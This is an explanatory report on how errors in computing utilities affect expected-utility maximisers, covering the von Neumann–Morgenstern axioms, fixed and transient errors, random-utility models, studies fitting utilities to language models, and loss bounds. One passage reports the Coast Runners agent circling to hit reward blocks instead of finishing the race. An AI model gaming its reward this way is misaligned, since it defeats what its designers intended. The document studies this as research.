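# How robust expected-utility maximisers are to errors in computing their own utility functions

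## What is an expected-utility maximiser, and how can its utility calculation go wrong?

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. This is the rule for choosing under uncertainty in expected-utility theory, the orthodox account of how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and values. Textbooks give the utilities as numbers in a table, but a real agent has to compute them through a physical process, perhaps in a computer chip or a nervous system, and any physical process can err. How badly these errors damage the agent's choices depends on how large and frequent they are, and on whether the agent's search for good options tends to find ones whose utilities it has miscalculated.

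### Utility, expected utility and the rule

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an option A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, each weighted by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes A:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the sum with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the walker stays dry whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

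If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same, with wet the worst and dry with free hands the best. But taking the umbrella is now worth 4, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. The sizes of the gaps between outcomes matter as well as their order, so an agent that has to compute its utilities can rank every outcome correctly and still choose the wrong option.

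### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic method for measuring how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, based on the risks the agent will accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains their method with three holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and someone offers you either Bangkok for certain or a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam. If you are indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is exactly 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the utility scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

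The method works only if the agent's preferences between lotteries are orderly enough. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states what "orderly enough" means, in four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. An agent that breaks this rule may trade A for B, B for C, and then pay to get A back.
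- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people say that no chance of death is small enough to accept for $10, yet the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then it stays so when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with some third prize C.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The converse holds too: any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. (The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth condition, that only the overall chances of the prizes matter and not the number of stages in which the lottery hands them out. The encyclopedia builds this into the set-up.)

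Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. Maurice Allais published the standard example in 1953, and it runs roughly as follows. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Remove the 66% chance of $2,400 from both sides and many of the same people switch, preferring a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Philosophers still argue over whether that is a mistake. Their argument is about whether maximising expected utility is the right rule, though, and an agent that does follow the rule can still get its utilities wrong. (Whether the theorem has anything to say about computation is a separate matter.)

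The theorem does not fix the scale of the utilities. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can have utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1, or of 1, 4 and 5, which are the first three multiplied by 4 with 1 added. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant does not change any of the maximiser's choices.

### An agent that scores plans

Suppose a program looks after a greenhouse with twenty beds on cold nights. The gardener has written a rule that gives each bed between 0 and 5 points for its condition in the morning and adds up the points. The program has a list of plans. For each plan, it works out what condition the beds will be in, computes the total, and compares that total with the best one so far. After going through the list, it carries out the plan with the highest total. For simplicity, assume the program knows for certain what each plan would lead to, so a plan's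 expected utility is just the utility of its one outcome.

There are two functions here. The gardener's rule is the reference utility function, U, the standard by which a score counts as right or wrong. The implemented utility function, Û, consists of the numbers that the chip actually returns. The evaluation error is the difference between them, e = Û − U. One night the list might look like this:

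| Plan | U | Û | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat all night | 82 | 80 | −2 |
| Heat until 3 a.m. | 78 | 83 | +5 |
| Cover the beds with fleece | 60 | 61 | +1 |
| Open the vents | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The program heats until 3 a.m., which is truly 4 points worse than the best plan, heating all night. The errors in the two plans' calculated utilities differ by 7 points in favour of stopping at 3 a.m., so that plan scores 3 points higher. If both utilities had been 5 points too high, the program would have chosen correctly, because equal errors don't change which plan scores higher.

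When outcomes are uncertain, an error in the utility of one outcome reaches the option in proportion to that outcome's probability:

e(A) = Σ P_A(o) · e(o)

Suppose the walker with the umbrella scores "dry with free hands" at 13 instead of 10. That outcome has a probability of 0.4, so the expected utility of leaving the umbrella rises from 4 to 5.2, which exceeds the 5 for taking it. An error of 2 would have raised it only to 4.8 and left the choice unchanged.

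All this assumes that U and Û are on the same scale. Suppose the specification assigns the three holidays utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1, but the machine computes 1, 4 and 5. Every number is different, yet the machine makes exactly the same choices. So we have to fix the zero and the unit before we can say how large an error is.

### Failures of other kinds

An agent can choose badly even when its utilities are correct. The walker might believe that the chance of rain is 0.4 when it is really 0.6. Leaving the umbrella then seems to be worth 6, and the walker gets wet because of a wrong belief. People often make this kind of mistake, for instance when they look only at a test result and ignore how common the disease is. Arithmetic mistakes can cause either kind of error. The greenhouse program makes a belief error if it miscalculates the chance of frost, and an evaluation error if it adds up the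 points for the beds incorrectly.

The program might also pick the right plan but fail to carry it out, because a valve jams and the heating never comes on. Or the right plan might never have been on its list. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who goes to the shop and forgets to buy soap. The shopper didn't score any option wrongly, but never thought of buying soap, which was possible and better by their own standards.

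People most often confuse evaluation errors with a badly chosen reference function. DeepMind (2020) describes an agent that steered a boat in the computer game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly, and they gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The best policy under that reward was to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. If U is the reward rule as the designers wrote it, the boat can do this with e equal to zero throughout. If U is instead what the designers intended, the same boat has a very large evaluation error. Mixing the two usages causes confusion, so from here on U is the function that the machinery is supposed to compute, whether or not that function was a wise choice.

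Whether a sensor fault counts as an evaluation error depends on how the agent uses the sensor. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, group sensory errors with software bugs because both can give a learning agent more or less reward than it should get. The two differ for an agent that forms beliefs about the world and then scores the outcomes: a faulty thermometer gives it a wrong belief, while a bug in the scoring software produces an evaluation error. If the agent's reward comes straight from the thermometer, the thermometer is part of the machinery that returns Û, so its faults are evaluation errors too.

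### Fixed and transient, small and gross

A fixed error recurs every time the agent evaluates the same input. If the program rounds each bed's score to the nearest half point, for example, a bed that should score 3.7 will always get 3.5. A transient error varies from one evaluation to the next, as when an analogue circuit gives slightly different readings. Repeating the calculation can therefore expose a transient error but not a fixed one.

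Errors also differ in size. Rounding and wavering are typically bounded noise, meaning that the error never exceeds some limit that is small compared with the differences that matter. A gross fault has no such limit. Suppose the program stores its totals as ordinary binary whole numbers, and a cosmic ray flips the twenty-first bit from the right in the total for opening the vents. The total changes from 9 to 1,048,585, so the program opens the vents on a freezing night, and the greenhouse ends up 73 points worse off than under the best plan.

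That fault was transient, but a gross fault can also be permanent. A 16-bit signed integer, a common way to store a number, holds values from −32,768 to 32,767. On many machines, a value one below the minimum wraps round to the maximum. A plan truly worth −32,769 would then score 32,767, the highest score possible, on every run. In this report, a fault-triggering input is an option whose description makes the calculation return a grossly wrong value.

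### Errors in the parts of a utility function

The greenhouse program builds its total from twenty smaller scores, and most utility functions of any complexity have parts of some sort. In 2011 a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong asked what happens when some of the parts misbehave. jimrandomh (2011), in *Value Stability and Aggregation*, called the parts "value fragments". A fragment might be one kind of preference, one person's welfare, one moment of time or one branch of an uncertain future. He listed five ways in which a fragment can go wrong:

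| Error | What goes wrong | In the greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The agent leaves out a fragment | The program skips bed 7, so a plan that lets it freeze loses nothing |
| Insertion | The agent adds a fragment that does not belong | The program awards points for a bed that the gardener dug up last year |
| Divergence | A fragment has a far larger magnitude than expected, possibly an infinite one | Bed 12 scores 1,048,580 instead of 4 |
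| Noise | Each fragment's estimate carries a random error | Every bed comes out a few tenths of a point too high or too low |
| Scaling | The agent counts a value far more or far fewer times than expected | A plan moves the plants into 2,000 trays, and the program scores each tray as a bed |

Divergence worried him most. The other nineteen beds are worth at most 95 points between them, so once bed 12 scores over a million, they have almost no effect on the choice. The same can happen across possible futures, where a very improbable outcome determines the choice if its utility is large enough. Much of his essay is about ways of combining the fragments other than adding them.

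The five items on the list don't match the distinctions above, and any of them could be fixed or transient. His "noise" also differs from bounded noise, because he allows the random errors to follow a Gaussian or log-normal distribution, neither of which has an upper limit. He had badly specified values in mind as well as malfunctions, so an item on his list is an evaluation error only where the agent departs from U as specified. One commenter, Will_Sawin, spoke of "actual" and "calculated" utility, which is close to the distinction between U and Û.

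Commenters objected to the essay's opening example, an agent that maximises total happiness minus pain, which jimrandomh called HapMax. HapMax meets a "utility monster", a creature (borrowed from the philosopher Robert Nozick) that gets so much pleasure from eating people that HapMax helps it to eat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, argued that this has nothing to do with instability, because feeding the monster is bad by human preferences but right by HapMax's own. Another commenter, Manfred, also saw no internal error, only a conflict between what the agent wants and what humans want. Both were right about the example. The monster really is that happy, so HapMax has calculated its utility correctly and e is zero.

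In his reply, jimrandomh changed the example to one with no monster, where a bug or a cosmic ray could still cause HapMax to treat an ordinary person as one. This is an evaluation error in the full sense. He also thought Yudkowsky had a different kind of stability in mind. A goal system is stable under self-modification if an agent that can rewrite its own future decision procedure would leave its goals unchanged. It is stable under localised errors, a property one commenter suggested calling "robustness", if a fault in one part does not drastically alter the whole. An agent can have either property without the other. HapMax might preserve its utility function indefinitely and still devote everything to one person because a flipped bit corrupted that person's score.

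PhilGoetz, also in the comments, argued for a stricter definition of instability, in which a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. He argued that a utility monster is a large change in the input. This rules out the monster as an example of instability, but not the cosmic ray, which changes one bit in the agent's memory and nothing in the world outside it.

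## Does expected-utility theory assume that utilities are computed correctly?

Neither the four axioms nor von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem refers to computation. Whether expected-utility theory still depends on correct computation depends on how we interpret the utility function. On the representation reading, utilities only summarise an agent's preferences, so nobody has to compute them and it is hard even to describe an evaluation error. On the mechanism reading, the agent chooses by calculating utilities, so errors are easy to describe, but the usual formulas do not include them.

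### Utilities as a summary of preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started with preferences between lotteries and derived utilities from them. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam need not have any numbers in their head. Similarly, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a rational agent picks an option with the highest expected utility but may use any mental process to do so. Habits, plans and even obedience to orders can lead to the best option, often with much less effort than calculation.

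An exercise in the textbook goes further. An agent can turn left, turn right, or sit down, compute the expected utilities of left and right, and then take the better one. If computing costs any time or effort, then either left or right is a better option than computing. The textbook's author, Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, a blog post from 2017, gives the full argument. Calculating always ends in going left or going right, so its expected utility is a weighted average of those two, minus the cost. Suppose left is worth 10, right is worth 6, calculating costs 1, and the agent thinks either result equally likely. Calculating is then worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, and going straight left is better. Changing the odds doesn't help, because an average of two numbers is never higher than the larger one. (The proof also assumes that the result of the calculation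 is independent of whatever the agent doesn't know about the world. Schwarz thinks exceptions would be very unusual, since the result depends only on the agent's own probabilities and utilities.)

The obvious objection is that the agent doesn't yet know that left is worth 10, which is why it wants to calculate. Schwarz considers two replies to his argument. The first is that calculating is a way of reaching a decision, like trusting one's instincts, and we should compare it only with other ways of reaching one. He is not convinced, because the agent would then need a process for choosing a process, and so on. The second is that the standard theory describes agents that have nothing to calculate. Such an agent gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what it knows, so if it knows its own probabilities and utilities, it already knows which option is best.

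The theory assumes correct utilities because it assumes that the agent is perfect at logic and arithmetic. The textbook illustrates how demanding this is with an example in which someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from facts you already know, so an ideal agent would be certain of it and collect the money. Such an agent can't miscalculate a utility and would never double-check one, since by Schwarz's argument a check that uses any resources is a waste.

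One way to avoid the problem is to say that real agents only behave as if they maximised expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, distinguishes this claim from the claim that the agent calculates with explicit utilities, and he uses the weaker "as if" version because it is enough for predicting behaviour. But he also reports an argument that acting as if one maximised is no easier than maximising. If the exact problem is computationally intractable, meaning it takes far more steps than any realistic machine could perform, then an agent that always chose correctly would still have solved it. Bales replies that the problem becomes tractable if the agent uses a coarser picture of the world or settles for an approximation. Both reduce accuracy, so an agent can fall short of the ideal even if it has no explicit utilities.

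### Utilities as the output of a calculation

On the mechanism reading, there is a calculation, and the agent does whatever comes out on top. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment, note that decision theory and artificial intelligence usually try to compute something like this:

argmax f(a), over all available actions a

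Given a function f that assigns every action a score, the formula returns the action with the highest score. It does not specify how to obtain the values of f.

Demski and Garrabrant describe two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He may not know which game it is, but for any given game he knows exactly what each sequence of button presses would do, and nothing in the game can affect his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, is smaller than that world, and is made of the same kinds of parts. Most formal models of rational agents describe someone like Alexei.

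The greenhouse program is in Emmy's position. The rule is to choose the plan with the highest utility U, but the chip returns the plan with the highest computed utility Û. The usual notation uses one symbol for both, so it cannot represent the error e, and the two plans are the same by definition.

The notation also leaves out the calculation's effects on the world. Calculating takes time, uses electricity and gives off heat. If the list of plans is long enough, the frost will arrive before the program has finished comparing them. A modeller can include such effects in the outcomes, as Schwarz did when he subtracted some utility for calculating, but otherwise EU(A) has no term for them. The world can also affect the calculation, for instance if the chip overheats and returns wrong totals.

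### The reply that the agent is simply maximising Û

A defender of the theory could deny that the greenhouse program made a mistake. The program stopped the heating at 3 a.m. because that plan had the highest Û, so the defender could argue that Û is its real utility function and that it maximised Û perfectly.

But we could say this about anything. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. It ends up where it started but three pennies poorer, so its preferences seem circular. But perhaps it liked bananas best at the first swap, carrots at the second and apples at the third, and so got what it wanted every time. More generally, we can assign positive utility to whatever an agent did and zero to everything else. Bales concludes that knowing only that an agent maximises expected utility tells us nothing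 about what it will do, unless we restrict the utility functions it might have. We also need a restriction to talk about errors, because without one nothing an agent did could count as an error.

The simplest restriction is to prefer simple utility functions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices between two options and picks the worse one a quarter of the time, at random. Any simple utility function will fail to fit about 250 of the choices. A function that fits all 1,000 must in effect list the mistakes, so it gets longer with every new choice, while the description "maximises a simple function, but errs a quarter of the time" stays the same length. We could shorten the function that fits every choice by having it reward random action, but then it would no longer measure how good the results are.

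(Random behaviour isn't always a sign of error. Against a strong opponent at rock-paper-scissors, throwing at random is the best way to win, so "number of wins" is a simple utility function that fits it.)

Simplicity can therefore identify transient errors, but it often fails with fixed ones, because a fixed error can itself follow a simple rule, such as rounding each bed's score to the nearest half point. Similarly, a rule that leaves out bed 7 is hardly more complicated than one that includes it. The program's behaviour doesn't show that the gardener wanted bed 7 to count, so the standard has to come from outside that behaviour.

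### Where the standard comes from

For a machine, the natural standard of correctness is the designer's specification, such as the gardener's note on how to score the beds. It is the clearest standard available because it exists independently of the machine, but it can have several layers. A typing mistake in the program causes an evaluation error if the standard is the gardener's note, whereas only a hardware fault does if the standard is the program text. People and animals have no designer's specification.

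An agent may also have a self-model, its own idea of what it values, against which its scores can be checked. Someone who turns down a job after adding up the pros and cons, and later notices that they counted the commute twice, will say they got it wrong without needing a designer to tell them. Schwarz's argument doesn't rule this out, because an agent that knows its utility function may still have utilities to calculate. It can know the rule for U without knowing all its values, just as you can know what a prime factor is without knowing the prime factors of 82,717. But the self-model depends on the same machinery as the scores, so if the two disagree, either could be wrong.

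The remaining option is the function that the mechanism was selected for. We say that a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning, since hearts exist because they pump. Similarly, a sense of taste might exist because it steered our ancestors towards food with plenty of energy, and an artificial neural network exists in its present form because it scored well in training. But selection rarely picks out a single function. In our ancestors' food, sweetness and energy mostly went together, so the history of selection may not settle which one taste is supposed to track. A sweetener without calories causes an evaluation error if taste is supposed to track energy, but not if it is supposed to track sweetness.

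These standards can give different results for the same agent, so e has no definite size until we choose one. The choice matters less for transient errors, which make the agent's scores inconsistent with each other, than for fixed errors, which make them differ only from the standard.

### Which errors break the axioms

Fixed errors in the utilities of outcomes don't break any of the axioms, provided the wrong values are finite. The walker who scores "dry with free hands" at 13 instead of 10 leaves her umbrella at home when she should take it, but her preferences are still coherent. She weights each score by the right probability and adds them up, so she ranks lotteries by the expected utility of Û. Any agent that ranks lotteries this way satisfies the axioms, whichever function it uses.

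Errors in scoring whole lotteries are different. Suppose a machine has the right utility for every outcome, one point per $100, but loses 0.1 points each time it adds another term to a sum. Here is how it scores the four lotteries in a variation on Allais's example that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979:

| Lottery | True expected utility | Terms in the sum | Machine's score |
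|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 for certain | 24.00 | 1 | 24.00 |
| 33% chance of $2,500, 66% of $2,400, 1% of nothing | 24.09 | 3 | 23.89 |
| 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing | 8.16 | 2 | 8.06 |
| 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing | 8.25 | 2 | 8.15 |

The machine chooses the certain $2,400 in the first pair and the $2,500 option in the second. Many people choose the same way, and these choices violate the independence axiom. The machine makes them because of a small, fixed error in how it adds.

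Transient errors break transitivity. Suppose an agent has three options, A, B and C, with true utilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Each time it evaluates an option, it adds an independent random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. When it compares A with B, the difference between the two scores has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141. The agent gets the order wrong whenever the difference comes out below zero:

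P(B scores above A) = Φ(−0.1 / 0.141) ≈ 0.24

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. B and C are also 0.1 apart, so the agent misorders them 24% of the time too. A and C are 0.2 apart, so it misorders them about 8% of the time.

If the agent makes three separate choices, A or B, B or C, and A or C, and evaluates both options afresh each time, its choices can form a cycle in two ways. It might choose A over B, B over C and C over A, with a probability of 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.08 ≈ 0.045, or B over A, C over B and A over C, with a probability of 0.24 × 0.24 × 0.92 ≈ 0.053. Its choices therefore form a cycle about 10% of the time, even though its true utilities rank the options consistently.

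The cycles come from evaluating the same option again and getting a different answer. If the agent evaluated each option only once and kept the scores, there would be no cycles, because three stored numbers always have an order, though that order may be wrong.

### Random-utility models

Psychologists and economists have long had to deal with people who choose differently when asked the same question twice. Their solution was to make utility random. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each time a person compares two things, each of them produces an impression that varies around some average. If the impressions are independent and normally distributed, the chance of choosing x over y is

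P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where μ is the average and σ the spread. This is the formula that gave 24% above, with μ as the true utility and σ as 0.1.

R. Duncan Luce, another psychologist, derived a similar model in 1959 from a different assumption, that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option has a positive weight, and the agent chooses it with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of the available options. People usually write the weights as exponentials of utilities, and the result is often called the Boltzmann rule, after a formula in physics. In Luce's model the odds multiply. If A beats B by 76 to 24, or about 3.2 to 1, and B beats C by the same odds, then A beats C by about 10 to 1, so the agent wrongly chooses C over A 9% of the time. Thurstone's model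 gives 8%, so it would take a great many choices to tell the two models apart.

Luce's assumption fails when two options are nearly the same. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take the car or the bus, and the bus company adds a second, identical bus. Under Luce's formula, the chance of going by bus rises from a half to two thirds, even though the commuter has no new reason to prefer the bus.

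*Random Expected Utility* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) combines this work with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. In its model, the agent draws a utility function at random and then calculates expected utilities from it without error. The paper gives the conditions under which choices between lotteries fit this model. One is that, ties aside, the agent never picks a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu. If B is a coin flip between A and C, its expected utility is always halfway between theirs, so B can never beat both. If the noisy agent above had that coin flip as its option B, B's true utility would still be 0.9, but with a fresh error on every score the agent would pick B from the three about 22% of the time. In principle, then, an experimenter could tell whether an agent's utilities vary or its calculation is noisy.

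Random-utility models let the theory accommodate noise while keeping a single underlying U, but the spread they describe may come from changes of mood or influences the observer can't see, rather than from error. The models also include any fixed error in an outcome's utility in the average. If the walker always scores a dry walk at 13 when it should be 10, the fitted μ will be 13, and the observer can't detect the mistake from any amount of choice data.

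### Fitting utilities to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted Thurstone's model to 23 large language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth, then showed each language model pairs of these and asked which it would prefer. They asked most questions ten times, swapped the order of the options, and turned the answers into probabilities. They then found the best-fitting averages and spreads and tested these on choices they had held back.

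The fit was better for larger models, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. In larger models, the utility fitted to a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, was also closer to the average of the utilities of its prizes, as the expected-utility rule requires. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have value systems, not merely a collection of opinions picked up in training.

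The low rate of cycles is less impressive than it looks, because noise rarely changes the order of two options with very different utilities, such as a kayak and an asteroid. In the example with A, B and C, the utilities were close enough that one triple in ten formed a cycle.

When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose whichever option was listed first and labelled "A". It always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always choosing "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders improved their predictions. But a small fixed bonus for the first option would produce the same answers, because it would change only close comparisons. Such a bonus would be an evaluation error, and averaging over both orders would hide it.

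Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, objected that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that coherent values should carry over to new cases. They took 100 of the original descriptions and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. If a model prefers some outcome to a kayak, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome to a kayak. So the model should choose each version over any fixed alternative at least as often as it chooses the version below it on the ladder.

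When the researchers asked the models to compare two versions on the same ladder, the models chose the better one 97% of the time. When the models instead compared each version with 30 outside statements, only 59.5% of the resulting sequences rose without a reversal, on average over 16 set-ups. The best set-up, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, scored 80%. Larger models weren't consistently better. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering raised their scores by 17 to 33 percentage points.

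This is a strict test, because one small dip anywhere in seven versions counts as a failure. If reversals were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would need only about 8% of the individual steps to go the wrong way. The overall trend was also usually upward, so the models do respond to how good an outcome is. The reversals don't look like transient noise. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers, and they typically chose the same option nearly every time. But fixed errors in the utilities of outcomes can't cause incoherence. It seems more likely that the errors belong to particular comparisons, so that an outcome's score depends on what it is compared with, in which case these models don't have a single Û.

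In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a more practical setting. Some software agents ask a language model how much their user would pay for, say, a particular flight, then fit a utility function to the answers and use it to choose. Ford and colleagues tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, and found large and persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, but an agent built this way calculates its utilities from those judgements.

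Even a good fit doesn't show that the fitted utilities affect what a model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the held-back choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that ranked either high or low on that model's own list. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the preferred version 77% of the time, so they could have done better work.

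A model might have ignored the prize because it didn't believe in the sponsor, but the models weren't ignoring the sponsor altogether, since the quality of their work fell when the promised outcome was harmful. The utilities fitted in this experiment summarise one kind of choice well. The experiment provides little evidence that the models compute these utilities and act on them in general, as the mechanism reading would require.

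Other researchers try to estimate preferences and mistakes together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a single utility function across fifteen kinds of economic choice task, along with a Boltzmann rule and a rate of "lapses", in which the language model picks an option at random regardless of utility. This separates mistakes between options of similar value from lapses, which can happen however much is at stake. But like other random-utility models, it cannot detect a utility that is always wrong by the same amount.

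### Whether anyone can exploit the errors

The usual argument against incoherent preferences is that they make an agent exploitable. In Bales's terminology, this means that someone can offer the agent a series of trades, each of which it accepts, that leaves it with a guaranteed loss. The agent that swapped its apple for a banana, a carrot and an apple again is an example. Philosophers have built such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, though some philosophers dispute the argument for completeness. Bales finds none for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any chance of some disaster, however tiny, but it gets a lower risk of disaster in return. A utility calculation that wrongly returned "infinity" for one outcome would make an agent violate continuity in this way.

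An agent with finite, fixed errors in its outcome utilities is not exploitable in this sense, because its preferences satisfy all the axioms. It can still make terrible deals. Someone who knows that the walker overvalues free hands can charge her too much to carry her umbrella for her. By her own calculation she gains, because the deal raises Û even though it lowers U.

Transient errors are easier to exploit, even without a cycle. Suppose the agent with options A, B and C re-evaluates everything at each offer. A trader offers to swap its A for B for a fee of 0.1, in units of utility. A is 0.1 better than B, so the swap would leave the agent 0.2 worse off, but it accepts about 8% of the time. Once it has B, the trader offers to swap it back for another 0.1. The agent accepts half the time, because the gain equals the fee. A round trip takes about 15 offers on average and leaves the agent with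 A again, minus 0.2. After 100 offers it will have lost around 1.4 in fees, which is nearly seven times the difference between its best and worst options. No single offer guarantees a loss, so this isn't strictly exploitation as Bales defines it, but over enough offers a loss is practically certain. If the agent kept its first scores for A and B, it would swap at most once.

Bales gives several reasons why even a very capable AI system might remain exploitable. A weakness does harm only if somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the means to do so. Even a coherent agent is open to lies and threats. The effort needed to become coherent could also go into something else, such as understanding the stock market better. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet they survive in a very competitive world. Bales therefore expects only some pressure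 towards coherence, strongest in situations that an agent meets often and where exploitation is a serious risk.

The trader in the example only has to know that the agent re-evaluates its options at every offer, and then keep making offers. He needs less knowledge than Bales's exploiters, who have to find a flaw in the agent's preferences.

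## How much is lost when every error is small?

If no evaluation error is larger than ε, a maximiser never chooses an option more than 2ε worse than the best one available. The 2ε bound also holds for gambles, and over a long series of choices the losses add up rather than compound. Errors of the same nominal size in the agent's beliefs can cause far larger losses.

### A single choice

Call the truly best option a\* and the option with the highest score â. The agent chooses â, and three things follow:

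1. U(â) ≥ Û(â) − ε, because the score of â is at most ε too high.
2. Û(â) ≥ Û(a\*), because the agent took the highest score.
3. Û(a\*) ≥ U(a\*) − ε, because the score of a\* is at most ε too low.

Putting the three lines together gives

U(â) ≥ U(a\*) − 2ε

The proof doesn't depend on the number of options, so the limit is the same for four plans or four billion. To lose the full 2ε, the agent has to overrate the option it chooses by ε and underrate the best one by ε. In the greenhouse table, the largest error was 5 points, so the program could have lost at most 10 points, but it lost 4.

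The same three lines apply to lotteries. The error in an expected utility is a weighted average of the errors in the outcomes' utilities, so it can't exceed ε, provided ε also covers any mistakes in the averaging itself. The machine in the variation on Allais's example scored every outcome correctly but lost up to 0.2 points when adding, so its ε is 0.2. Its one wrong choice, the certain $2,400, had an expected utility 0.09 points below that of the better option, well within the limit of 2ε, or 0.4.

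### Options with a clear lead

If the best option leads every other by more than 2ε, the agent will always choose it, because its score is at least U(a\*) − ε and every other option scores less than that, even with an error of +ε. With errors of up to 5 points, the greenhouse program can't choose any plan worth less than 72. It might rank the two heating plans in the wrong order, but it will never pick the fleece (60) or the open vents (9).

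So small errors change only close decisions, where the wrong choice loses little utility. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* uses this to prove a stronger result for agents that choose repeatedly between two actions. For a single choice, suppose the gap between the two actions' true utilities is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.01. The agent can choose wrongly only if the gap is at most 0.02, which happens 2% of the time, and then it loses at most 0.02. Its average loss is therefore at most 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, a fiftieth of the 2ε limit. Halving ε cuts this bound on the average loss to a quarter.

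More generally, Farahmand assumed that the chance of a gap smaller than t is at most c·t^ζ, where c and ζ (zeta) are constants that depend on the problem. The larger ζ is, the rarer close decisions are. The loss then shrinks in proportion to ε^(1+ζ), so it falls faster than the error whenever ζ is above zero. In a simulated walk along a chain of 500 positions, the loss had fallen to about a seventieth of its initial size by the time the error had fallen to a tenth. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) applies this observation by changing how a learning program computes its values, so that the gap widens while the best action stays best. It reports significantly better performance.

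### Repeated choices

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent that acts in an endless series of steps and gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each. The agent cares less about later steps, and the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, determines how much less. Utility one step later counts γ times as much, utility two steps later γ² times as much, and so on. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of the total

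u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

If γ is 0.99 and the agent can get at most 1 at each step, its total can be at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Lemma 8 in the paper extends the one-shot proof to policies. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of the agent's actions and observations. If the agent's estimate of the total is within ε of the truth for every policy and every history, the policy it chooses is at most 2ε worse than the best, which makes the agent a 2ε-optimiser.

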